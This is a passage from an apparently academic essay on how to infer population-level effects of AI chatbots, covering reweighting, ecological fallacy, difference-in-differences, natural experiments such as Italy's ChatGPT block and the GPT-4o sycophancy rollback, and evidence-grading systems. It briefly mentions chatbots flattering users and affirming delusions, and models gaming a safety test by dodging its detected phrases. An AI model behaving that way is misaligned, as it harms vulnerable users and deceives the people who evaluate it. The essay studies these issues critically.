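This is the same kind of weighted average as the one for medical prompts, with ages in place of types of case. Whether it is valid depends on why the cities differ. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills tend to improve with age but don't influence the effect. New Yorkers have better skills. If this is because they are older, the researchers need to adjust the result. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just learn earlier, the researchers should carry the result over unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. The data on skills look the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know why skills differ before they can choose.

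Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They mark every part that may differ between the two populations and assume that unmarked parts work the same way in both. A result carries over if researchers can break the effect into parts that are the same in both populations, which they can take from the experiment, and parts that they can measure in the new population by observation alone. If every part may differ, researchers can't use the trial and have to study the new population from scratch.

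Another of their examples concerns a surrogate, or proxy outcome. If a trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will look for new ways to lower cholesterol, and the distribution of cholesterol levels in the population will change, making the trial's average result out of date. Researchers may still be able to use the trial's results for each cholesterol level, weighted by how common that level now is among people who take the drug, but only if nothing else has changed. Tests of chatbots face a similar risk. If companies train models to score well on a test for affirming delusions, the models may avoid the phrases that the test detects and encourage delusions in other ways. The score would improve, but it would no longer predict harm as it did before.

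These formulas adjust a result from one population to another at the same level, but they do not convert an effect on individuals into an effect on a society. Reweighting the trial of job applicants by age or education would re-estimate the 20-point advantage for a different mix of applicants, but the trial has no data on what happens when everyone uses AI.

Observational data often cover people whom a trial left out, so researchers may want to use a small trial to check a large observational study before trusting the study for everyone else. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trial can show that the observational estimates are biased but cannot, without further assumptions, show that they are accurate for every type of person. Even if the two agree closely, the bias could be large in a group so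 small that the trial would be very unlikely to reveal it. Validation becomes possible if researchers assume that the bias changes smoothly, so that similar people have similar bias. That assumption may be reasonable for most chatbot users, but it is least secure for rare groups, such as people at the start of a psychotic illness.

### From a population down to a person or a model

The opposite mistake, called the ecological fallacy, is to treat a trend in a population as proof about its members. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson used US census data from 1930 to compare immigration and illiteracy. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 (−0.46 after a later correction to the data). Among individuals the correlation was +0.12, so foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The pattern reversed because immigrants tended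 to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

The same reversal could occur with chatbots, as in this invented example.

| | Heavy chatbot users | Psychosis diagnoses per 10,000 heavy users | Diagnoses per 10,000 others | Diagnoses per 10,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Province A | 60% | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Province B | 20% | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |

Province A has three times Province B's share of heavy chatbot users and almost twice its diagnosis rate, yet in both provinces heavy users have a lower diagnosis rate than other people. The higher rate in A might have another cause, such as more drug use, so a population trend cannot by itself prove a claim about individual users. The lower rates among heavy users do not rule out harm from chatbots either, because the figures could look the same if chatbots also harmed people who never used them. Data on individuals therefore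 cannot refute a society-level claim by themselves.

Even when AI has caused a trend, the trend does not show which individual cases AI caused. Suppose chatbots raise the number of first psychotic episodes in a group of heavy users from 100 to 150 a year. At least 50 of the 150 patients would have stayed well that year without a chatbot, but the totals do not identify them. A court deciding about one patient would need that person's chat logs and medical history. Similarly, the fall in young people's employment in US occupations exposed to AI does not show that any particular graduate lost or failed to find a job because of AI.

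A national trend is even less informative about a particular model, because it combines the effects of every product in use. The chatbots that Aquilina and colleagues tested differed greatly in how often they affirmed delusions. If chatbots made psychosis more common, dividing the blame equally would probably give some companies too much and others too little.

Population data are still the right evidence for claims about populations. A government considering a national rule needs to know the effect on all residents, including those who never use AI, and it can act without knowing which individuals the rule would protect.

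### When a chain of evidence holds

Defenders of the upward argument can reply that a chain of well-tested links is good evidence, even if nobody has tested the whole chain at once. For example, paying parents to send their children to school depends on parents wanting the money, a school being close enough, and the government making the payments. These conditions hold in many countries, and 25 of 29 estimates from different places found that such payments raised attendance. The size of the effect varied widely, so the chain predicted the effect's direction better than its size.

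When researchers have measured every link, they can multiply the results. In an invented example, 100 million people use a chatbot. In a given year 2% of them encounter a harmful behavior, 5% of those adopt a false belief because of it, 40% of these still hold it a year later, and half of these would not have picked it up elsewhere:

100,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20,000 people

If each of the four shares could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer lies between 1,250 and 320,000. This range is wide but excludes zero, and researchers could narrow it most by better measuring the least certain share.

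The links in the chain of evidence also have to fit together, and those for delusions do not yet. The existing studies used different chatbots and measured different things: affirmation, the potential to distort beliefs, and confidence about a rule. Multiplying their results would give a number without a clear meaning. Stronger evidence would come from measuring how often one chatbot affirms delusions in real use, and then how the same kind of affirmation affects its users. A weak link does not show that society is safe, because harm may occur in another way.

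The final link can also be zero or negative, as in the job example, and then we can infer little about the total from the earlier links. How likely this is depends on the outcome. People compete for jobs, so one applicant's gain may be another's loss, and trials of individuals are a poor guide to total employment. One person's psychosis does not make a neighbor healthier, so if a good trial showed that a chatbot caused psychosis in its users, those cases would probably add to the total. Loneliness may even spread, because someone who stops calling friends leaves them with less company too. In that case, a trial that measured only users would understate the harm to society.

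## Removing or changing AI exposure in a population

Hill asked of any preventive action, "Does it in fact prevent?" For a society-level claim about AI, the action might be a company withdrawing a chatbot or a government blocking one, and the outcome is the rate of harm in the whole population. Parikh and colleagues point out that such changes create natural experiments, for instance when a platform alters its safety filters. Several such changes have already happened, but the published results mostly concern work and trading, not mental health or beliefs.

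### Difference-in-differences

If harm falls after an AI system is removed, the removal may not be the cause, since rates of illness change for many reasons. Difference-in-differences, the method used in the Danish study of chatbots at work, accounts for this by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. In a hypothetical example, a companion chatbot company bars everyone under 18, and researchers count hospital visits for mental health crises.

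| Age | Visits per 100,000 before | Visits per 100,000 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 (barred) | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| 18–19 (not barred) | 52 | 50 | −2 |

Subtracting the older group's change from the younger group's gives an estimated effect of −6 − (−2) = −4 visits per 100,000. This is correct only if visits among 16–17-year-olds would also have fallen by 2, to 48, if the company had done nothing. This is the parallel-trends assumption, which allows the two groups to start at different levels but requires that they would have changed by the same amount without the limit.

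Researchers can't check the assumption directly because they can't observe what would have happened to the younger group without the limit, but they can check whether visits in the two groups changed at similar rates in earlier years. If visits had already been falling by 5 a year among 16–17-year-olds and by 2 among 18–19-year-olds, most of the apparent effect would be an old trend continuing.

When the groups start far apart, the result also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose the comparison group had gone from 200 visits to 190. Subtracting its change of −10 gives an effect of +4, which suggests the limit did harm. In percentage terms, the comparison group fell by 5%. The same percentage fall would have taken the younger group to 47.5, which suggests the limit prevented 3.5 visits. Choosing a comparison group with a similar starting rate, as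 in the table, largely avoids this problem.

Chance variation also makes effects on rare outcomes hard to detect. With a million people in each age group, the 95% interval around −4 runs from about −13 to +5. Researchers would need about 9.6 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the United States has fewer 16–17-year-olds than that.

The estimate is also an average over all minors, most of whom may never have used the product. If 10% of them did, and the limit affected nobody else, then 4 fewer visits per 100,000 minors means 40 fewer per 100,000 users. A drop that large is plausible only if users had far more crises than other adolescents or if the limit prevented most of their crises. When a product has few users, a large estimated effect is therefore a reason to look for another explanation.

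In each of Hill's examples, someone acts after noticing a problem, which raises another concern. A company under pressure may restrict its chatbot just after an unusually bad few months, when the rate of harm would probably have fallen anyway. Changes that companies or governments make for reasons unrelated to the harm are better evidence.

### A withdrawn update and an age limit

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it completed the release the next day, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

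This follows Hill's sequence closely, since the company suspected a cause and removed it. But OpenAI's account includes no outcome for users' well-being, and nobody appears to have published one since. Measuring one would be hard because ChatGPT's users received and lost the update at nearly the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group, and five days is too short to affect diagnosis rates measurably. Researchers with access to the chat logs could still check whether users expressed more delusional ideas during those days than in the weeks before and after.

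Before the release, OpenAI had used a better design, an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users, normally chosen at random, and compares them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI's test measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. If the test had measured other outcomes, such as sleep and mood through a short questionnaire, it could have provided evidence about harm to users.

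Character.AI, a platform on which people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited minors to two hours a day and reduced the limit over time. It also introduced a system for checking ages and planned other features for minors, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

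The age limit supplies a comparison group, as in the invented example, but no published study appears to have measured its effect on adolescents' mental health. Any such study will have to account for weak enforcement. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily young people could sign up with a false age, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about the new checks. Because some minors stay on the platform by posing as adults, the limit's measured effect would be smaller than the effect of full removal.

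The date may also distort the comparison, because exams and holidays may affect 16–17-year-olds, who are mostly at school, differently from 18–19-year-olds. Researchers could repeat the calculation for the same months of the previous year and subtract the result. If crisis visits had also fallen by 3 more in the younger group than in the older group that year, the estimate would drop from 4 prevented visits to 1.

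The limit may also have done harm. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that losing the chatbots could put some young people at risk of self-harm or suicide. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of users' own accounts, some users describe age restrictions as the loss of something that helped them cope, and ask for time to adjust. These accounts do not show how often such harm occurs, but they are a good reason to measure crisis visits weekly during a withdrawal of access instead of waiting for annual figures.

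### Service outages

Outages cut off many people's access to AI at unplanned times, and they happen often enough to study repeatedly. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a public registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026.

Wu combined the registry with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people run automated trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was still at 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Existing programs traded as usual, so the traders seem to depend on AI to write software but not to run it. Releases of programs unrelated to trading did not change either, so a general problem with the blockchain is an unlikely explanation for the drop. The lack of change is a little puzzling, though, if AI helps people write those programs too.

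*Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) describes a study of eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023, which averaged about two hours. Trading volume was roughly 10% lower than usual during the outages. The decline began only after about 30 minutes, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders.

These are good estimates of the effects of losing AI for a few hours, but a short outage may only postpone work. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days. Some put tasks off until the study ended, some accepted lower quality, and some asked other people for help, which they had avoided because it felt like a burden. The study had no comparison group, but it shows why the effects of the first days without AI may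 not predict the effects of a year without it.

Outage studies can also underestimate a tool's effects. Wu cites research on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. Their pace during the outage therefore didn't show how fast they would have worked if they had never used the assistant. If chatbots have lasting effects on habits or beliefs, outage studies will miss those effects for the same reason.

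None of these studies measured mental health, but outages could still provide evidence of acute dependence. For example, researchers could compare calls to crisis lines during outages with calls at the same hour on other days.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off users there until April 28. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban is a useful natural experiment because the regulator gave no warning and acted to protect privacy, not in response to ChatGPT's economic effects. Their study used the stock market value of Italian firms, and a summary by Washington University in St. Louis says the ban reduced firms' productivity. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, so records of people's work are more direct evidence of productivity.

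Two studies used such records from GitHub, and they disagree about inexperienced programmers.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before and four after the block began | Eight weeks before the block, four during and four after |
| Main outcome | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of projects started and code changes saved or submitted |
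| Overall effect of the block | No clear change | 6.4% less output |
| Effect on less experienced users | More output, and more of it accepted | 15.2% less output |

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* that the share of users who produced something on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.9 to +2.1. Among users with newer accounts, it rose by about 2 points from a base of 23%. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code or distracting them. After they corrected for testing many outcomes, the increase in beginners' output was no longer significant on their main measure (p = 0.18), but the improvement in quality, measured by how many proposed changes project owners accepted, remained highly significant.

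An earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead emphasized a drop in software releases in the first two working days. Any single result is weaker evidence when researchers can choose among many outcomes after the event.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argue that the studies disagree because four days are too few to capture the effects of losing ChatGPT. But their own weekly estimates are evidence against this, because output was already 7.9% lower in the first week of the block, most of which Kreitmeir and Raschky also cover. The results more likely differ because the studies used different comparison countries, outcomes and users. For instance, Kreitmeir and Raschky counted roughly the newer half of accounts as less experienced, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted only the newest quarter.

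Both studies checked for parallel trends and found no significant differences before the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky also ran placebo tests, as if the block had begun a week earlier or before Easter in 2022, and found no similar pattern. But both studies calculated their uncertainty from variation between users, and the block happened only once, in one country. Anything else that affected Italian programmers that April would have affected thousands of them together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than either study reports.

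Some Italians also evaded the block. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs had distorted their results by examining only the first week, when they thought few people would have been using VPNs. The early jump in searches makes that a weak test. But evasion would probably make the block's effect look smaller than it was, so it cannot easily explain the fall in output.

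Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool that remained available, by comparing programming languages that Copilot supported with languages that it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They consider these figures similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference is well within the margin of error, but switching would also produce a smaller fall in the supported languages, so the test cannot rule out a moderate amount of switching.

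The Italian block shows that researchers can study a national withdrawal of AI, but its effect on programmers remains unsettled. No study appears to have measured its effect on Italians' mental health or beliefs.

### Facebook as a precedent

Research on social media has gone further, studying populations as a product arrived and using randomized experiments to test its removal. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the public in September 2006 (Medical Xpress, 2022). In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates of its arrival with surveys of students' mental health. They compared changes at colleges where Facebook had arrived with changes at others, using a form of difference-in-differences.

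Students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college, and more of them reported that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. Further evidence suggested that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavorably with others. Because Facebook arrived at different colleges on different dates, a single national event, such as an election, cannot easily explain the results. But Facebook chose the order, so the study depends on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, average mental health would have changed by the same amount across the colleges being compared.

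When a technology reaches different places at different times, researchers can also get the wrong answer by choosing the wrong comparison group. Suppose Facebook lowers well-being at a college by a further 2 points each year, starting in the year it arrives. College A gets it in 2004 and college B in 2005. Both lose 2 points during 2005, so comparing B with A shows no effect. Comparing B with a college that doesn't have Facebook yet gives the correct answer, a loss of 2 points.

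The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues used random assignment instead, paying some existing social media users to deactivate their accounts for several weeks. Zhao and colleagues summarize this research as showing that leaving social media can increase people's offline social activities and improve their well-being. They based their own trial of giving up AI on this research, including the comparison with people who abstained for only one day.

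The two kinds of study estimate different effects. Braghieri and colleagues estimated the effect of a network arriving in a whole community, including on students who do not join, whereas Allcott's team estimated the effect of one person leaving while most of their friends stay. Because of interference, these effects could even have opposite signs, as in this invented college.

| Students | Average well-being (0–100) |
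|---|---|
| Everyone, before Facebook arrives | 70 |
| The 80% who join | 66 |
| The 20% who do not join and feel left out | 62 |
| Everyone, after Facebook arrives | 65.2 |

In a hypothetical example, Facebook's arrival lowers students' average well-being by 4.8 points, but a student who then leaves feels left out and falls from 66 to 62. A trial that paid a few students to leave would therefore find that Facebook benefits its users by 4 points, and both results would be correct. The actual studies both found harm. Together they make a stronger case against Facebook than either does alone, but neither replicates the other, because one measures the effect of Facebook's arrival and the other measures the effect of a few people leaving.

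The trial by Zhao and colleagues is the chatbot counterpart of the deactivation research. Participants gave up AI while nearly everyone else in their society still had it. Loneliness fell more among those who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer, so the effect of giving up AI may depend on how much it has become part of a person's routine. Nobody has published a chatbot study comparable to the one by Braghieri and colleagues. ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, so researchers have no sequence of arrival dates to compare.

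### What a change after a removal can mean

Even a convincing difference-in-differences estimate shows only the effect of a particular measure. To conclude that AI had been causing the harm, researchers also need to know how people responded to the measure and what else changed.

Many people who lose access to one chatbot will switch to another. One participant in the diary study by Oh and colleagues already moved between ChatGPT and Grok rather than ask other people. If 60% of the users barred by the hypothetical age limit adopt an equally harmful chatbot, the limit removes only 40% of the exposure. The fall of 4 visits then implies that removing all of it would have prevented 10. If the new chatbot is more harmful than the old one, visits could rise even though the original product was dangerous. Switching is part of the effect a government wants to measure when it evaluates an age limit,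 but it hides whether companion chatbots cause crises. This is why Zhao's team blocked dozens of AI services and not just ChatGPT.

Companies may also make several changes at once. Character.AI combined time limits, age checks and new features. OpenAI's update combined new training signals, changes to memory and more recent data, and withdrawing the update reversed all of them. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that the combination may have caused the problem. Testing one change at a time might not have revealed this, so researchers would have had to assign different combinations to different users.

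Some harm may fade slowly or be irreversible, as at Hill's nickel refinery. Effects can also appear late. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt no more competent or autonomous than the others when the trial ended, but they did two weeks later. And if losing a chatbot distresses some users at first, crisis visits could rise for a month and then fall below their old level. The age limit would then look harmful in the first month but might look beneficial over the whole year. Researchers should therefore choose both periods in advance and report the results for each.

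Finally, a measure may work through something other than the suspected cause, as draining a swamp can. An age limit might reduce crises by giving adolescents more sleep, or by prompting parents who hear about it to watch their children more closely. Comparing 16–17-year-olds with 18–19-year-olds would not remove the effect of parents' attention, because parents probably supervise the younger group more.

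Shimonovich and colleagues recommend checking outcomes that the exposure could not plausibly affect. If hospital visits for broken arms also fell by 4 per 100,000 among 16–17-year-olds relative to the older group, the limit is probably not the reason crisis visits fell. Researchers could separate the effect of lost sleep from that of the conversations by comparing the full limit with one that applies only at night. If both prevented the same number of crises, lost sleep would be the better explanation for those crises.

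### Studies that companies and governments could plan

Many of these problems arise because researchers begin studying an event only after it has happened. A company that already plans to launch or restrict a product could design the change so that others can learn from it.

The simplest way to vary exposure is to launch a product region by region in a random order. If a company divides a country into 40 regions and adds ten every three months, researchers can compare regions that have the product with those still waiting. Every region gets it within a year, so the company only has to delay some launches. The order would not depend on anything else about the regions, unlike the order in which Facebook reached the colleges. People in the waiting regions could still use a VPN or a rival product, and the wait may be too short for slow harms to appear.

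In such a study the region is the unit of analysis, so large populations can give a false sense of precision. The loss depends on how similar people in the same place are:

effective sample size = number of people / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of people in each place, and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between places. Suppose a study covers 100 towns of 20,000 people each and ρ is 0.001. The 2 million residents then provide about as much information as 95,000 independent people. Adding towns would help much more than adding residents in the same towns.

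A company could also assign a new version of its chatbot to different shares of users in different communities, as Crépon and colleagues did with job-search help. In this invented example, the new version flatters users less, and researchers measure loneliness on a 100-point scale.

| Share of a town's users with the new version | Loneliness of those who have it | Loneliness of the town's other users |
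|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Half | 47 | 49 |
| All | 45 | – |

An ordinary A/B test in the middle town would find that the new version lowers loneliness by 2 points. But users there without the new version are also 1 point less lonely than users in the first town, perhaps because friends who have it call them more often. Moving everyone to the new version lowers loneliness by 5 points, more than twice the A/B estimate. The researchers should also survey people who don't use the chatbot, since their friends may call them more too.

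When researchers cannot assign exposure, they can randomize encouragement. For example, they might give a random half of a group a small payment or a reminder to stop using a chatbot, then let each person decide. If the encouragement affects people only by changing whether they abstain, and makes nobody less likely to abstain, researchers can correct for partial compliance as they would for a contaminated control group.

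Suppose 30% of people who receive the offer abstain, compared with 5% of those who don't, and that people who receive it are 0.03 standard deviations less lonely on average. Among people who abstain because of the offer, the effect of abstaining is 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12 standard deviations. Because the offer changes the behavior of only a quarter of the group, the study needs about 16 times as many people as one with full compliance. It also doesn't measure the effect on people whose behavior the offer doesn't change, who may be the most dependent. A reminder that describes chatbots as dangerous could make people anxious even if they keep using them, which would make this calculation wrong. Researchers can use the same method to encourage AI use, provided they have no reason to expect harm.

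When researchers can't randomize, they can use existing records to imitate the trial they would have liked to run. This method, called target trial emulation, is one of those that Parikh and colleagues recommend. Researchers first write a protocol for the ideal trial, then follow it as closely as the records allow. The table shows both steps for a study of adolescents who give up companion chatbots.

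| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Current users aged 13 to 17 who have never had a diagnosis of depression | The same, according to earlier records |
| What they do | Stop for 12 months, or carry on | The same |
| Who decides | The researchers, by lot | The adolescents, with adjustment for mood, sleep, family and other recorded differences |
| When follow-up starts | On the day of the draw | On a fixed date when each person is eligible and has stopped or carried on |
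| Outcome | A new depressive episode within 12 months | The same |

The starting date is easy to get wrong. Suppose 1,000 adolescents use a chatbot in January, 100 of them become depressed during the year, and 60 of those 100 then stop using it because they feel too ill. A researcher who groups people by their use at the end of the year finds depression in 40 of the 940 remaining users (4.3%) and in all 60 who stopped. The chatbot appears to protect people, although these figures contain no evidence that it does. Grouping everyone by their use in January avoids the error. But emulating a trial does not remove confounding from unrecorded differences, so it provides weaker evidence than an actual trial with the same protocol.

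All of these designs need data that no single organization holds. AI companies would have to provide the dates and regions of each change, the version each group of users received, and the number of users by age. Competing companies would have to report their numbers too, so that researchers could measure switching between products. Health authorities would have to supply weekly counts of diagnoses and crisis visits by age and district, because a company's records omit people who do not use its product.

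Outsiders can collect some of this without help, as Wu did partly from providers' public status pages. Changes in a chatbot's behavior are harder for them to see. OpenAI did not actively announce its April 2025 update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It later admitted that it had put too little in its release notes, and has since promised to announce even subtle changes.

A study of a staggered launch would need only totals by region and week, not individual conversations or medical records. Studies that randomize individual users would have to link each person's assignment to their later medical records. A national statistics office could do this without giving the company the records, much as Statistics Denmark linked workers' survey answers to their earnings. The company would have to agree before the launch, because its order can't be randomized afterward.

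## How much weight experiment should carry for each kind of claim

Companies have rarely launched or withdrawn an AI product in a way that lets researchers measure its effects on a population. Society-level claims must currently be judged from many experiments on models, some trials with users and very few experiments on populations. Medical researchers have long argued about how much such evidence should count. Some rank studies by design, some ask for evidence of a mechanism as well as an association, and some would stop ranking studies and measure effects instead.

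### Ranking evidence by design

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used system for rating evidence in medical reviews and guidelines, according to Shimonovich and colleagues. Reviewers assign one of four levels to the whole body of evidence on a question.

| Level | What the reviewers believe |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate |
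| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

Randomized trials start with a high rating and other studies with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are biased, imprecise, inconsistent or indirect, or if researchers have probably left unwelcome results unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational studies if the studies show a large effect or a dose-response relationship, or if any remaining confounding would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

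The best argument for this system is that randomization balances causes nobody thought to measure, and that a fixed starting point makes it harder for reviewers to favor studies whose results they like. In Hill's review of imipramine, for example, the uncontrolled studies were far more favorable than the controlled trials. Observational evidence can still reach the highest rating. GRADE reviewers usually add one level for a risk ratio above 2 and two levels for a ratio above 5. The lowest estimate for smoking and lung cancer is 9, so the evidence for that link can rise from low to high without any trials.

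Critics objected that observational studies lost two levels before anyone had looked for flaws. In 2019 the GRADE working group therefore let reviewers start these studies at high certainty too, provided they use ROBINS-I, a tool for comparing each study with the ideal trial it is meant to imitate. Most still drop to low because of confounding or how people were selected into the study. But reviewers now have to give the reason, and a good natural experiment may drop fewer levels.

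GRADE works less well when the experiment and the claim are at different levels of analysis. Suppose reviewers want to know whether chatbots make psychosis more common, and have only the experiment by Aquilina and colleagues with simulated users. The experiment starts at high certainty and can lose two levels for indirectness, which leaves it at low. A sound comparison of diagnosis rates between provinces could also end at low, even though only the comparison counted any patients. Reviewers might find other reasons to mark the experiment down, but subtracting levels is a crude way to account for its measuring a different outcome in a different unit.

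### Association and mechanism

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a cause in medicine normally takes evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. This view is a form of evidential pluralism. Williamson explains in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019) that researchers need to show that a mechanism exists but don't need to know its details.

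Knowing how a cause would work helps researchers rule out other explanations for a correlation. Williamson lists twelve besides causation, including confounding and chance. Two of the less familiar ones matter for AI. One is that two things may increase over the same years for unrelated reasons, as chatbot use and psychosis diagnoses may have done. The other is that their definitions may overlap, which happens when doctors count a case as "AI psychosis" only if the patient used a chatbot.

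Williamson gives the example of a tongue-in-cheek randomized trial that a doctor published in 2001. In 2000, people prayed for a randomly chosen half of a group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and the trial found that those patients had had shorter stays. Under GRADE, this evidence would start with a rating of high. But no known mechanism would let a prayer shorten a hospital stay that ended years earlier, so the sensible conclusion is that the result was a fluke.

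In other cases researchers did not need a trial. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply the blood with oxygen, but a machine can add the oxygen outside the body. In observational studies the machine raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood exactly how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomized trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson argues that these trials were unnecessary. His other example is the International Agency for Research on Cancer's decision to classify aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, as a cause of cancer. Between the agency's two reviews, the evidence from patients hardly changed, but the evidence about the mechanism became strong.

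Some pluralists reject the two-part requirement. In 2009 Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson sorted Hill's viewpoints into direct evidence, evidence about mechanisms and "parallel" evidence from related studies. But Howick has since objected that doctors accepted aspirin and general anesthesia without knowing how they worked. Williamson replies that enough good trials can show that some mechanism must exist, even if nobody knows what it is. That seems right, but it means the second requirement adds little when the trials are very good. Williamson defends the requirement by arguing that trials are rarely that good.

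Howick also collected cases in which a convincing mechanism misled doctors. This is a greater danger for AI research than the neglect of mechanisms that Williamson criticizes in medical reviews. AI researchers can easily demonstrate mechanisms, from flattery to false claims, but they have few good measurements of whether harm in a population rises with exposure. A pluralist looking at the evidence on chatbots and psychosis should ask for better diagnosis data before another experiment on a model.

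### Measuring the effect and its errors

Rothman and Greenland would drop checklists. They compare a study to a measurement, like measuring a carpet, except that the possible errors include who took part, what the researchers recorded and which confounders they missed. Nearly every study has nearly every type of error, so it is much more useful to estimate how much confounding affects a study's result than to say only that confounding is present.

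Researchers can sometimes test rival explanations without a trial, as they did in a dispute about estrogen. Women who took it after menopause had more cancer of the lining of the womb. Skeptics suggested that estrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor, who found cancers that would otherwise have been found later. If estrogen causes cancer, the risk should grow with years of use, but if it only leads to earlier detection, the risk should be highest among women who have just started, because the bleeding begins early. Among recent users, the association was as strong in long-term users as in short-term ones, so earlier detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases.

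Researchers could treat "AI psychosis" the same way. If doctors find more cases only because news stories prompt them to ask about chatbots, recorded cases should jump after heavy press coverage, even in months when chatbot use stays flat. If chatbots cause the illness, cases should rise and fall with chatbot use.

This approach suits jobs data especially well. The payroll study's gap shrinks after controlling for education and other factors, and estimating how much of that reduction is due to confounding would be more useful than judging whether the remaining gap is "significant". But the approach requires a lot of expertise, and Rothman and Greenland accept that a judge in court could not readily apply it. It also offers little help with indirect evidence, such as a chatbot's replies to simulated users, which don't measure the psychosis rate even imprecisely.

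The three approaches complement each other. Measurement is the best guide when a study tests the claim itself, mechanisms help connect a study to a claim at another level, and GRADE's four levels are a convenient way to report the result. But none of them determines how much an indirect experiment should change anyone's mind. Working that out requires examining how the experiment differs from the claim and doing a little arithmetic.

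### Four questions to ask of an experiment

An experiment should carry more weight for a claim the more closely it matches that claim: it should change the same exposure, measure the same outcome, study the same unit (such as a model, a person or a town), and take place in a similar setting.

More, Bampidis and colleagues (2024) describe studies in which researchers temporarily remove workers from their workplace to see whether their asthma improves, in *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the European Food Safety Authority. If the claim is that the workplace makes these workers' asthma worse, all four answers are good, because the exposure, outcome, unit and setting match. The design is also close to Hill's examples of an experiment.

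The choice of which outcome to measure can reverse a study's conclusion. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a randomized trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. While practicing mathematics, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave only guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The practice scores are therefore good evidence that a chatbot helps students complete exercises, but they are misleading about whether students learn mathematics.

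When a claim is about groups, researchers sometimes have to randomize whole groups instead of individuals. More and colleagues mention schools, families and neighborhoods, and say that one reason to randomize them is to measure group effects. If a claim is about what happens to a school when every student has a chatbot, giving chatbots to half of each class won't test it, because the other half can borrow them, copy from their friends or lose their study partners.

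Setting is the hardest of the four to judge, because no two settings are identical and most differences don't matter. Williamson, one of the pluralists, describes two chemicals for which the cancer agency found animal studies but no relevant studies of people. The agency accepted benzo[a]pyrene as a human carcinogen because researchers had worked out how it caused cancer in animals and had excellent evidence that human bodies work the same way. It did not accept d-limonene, which caused cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have. Both sets of animal experiments were sound, but the agency could judge which results applied to people because the steps between exposure and disease were known.

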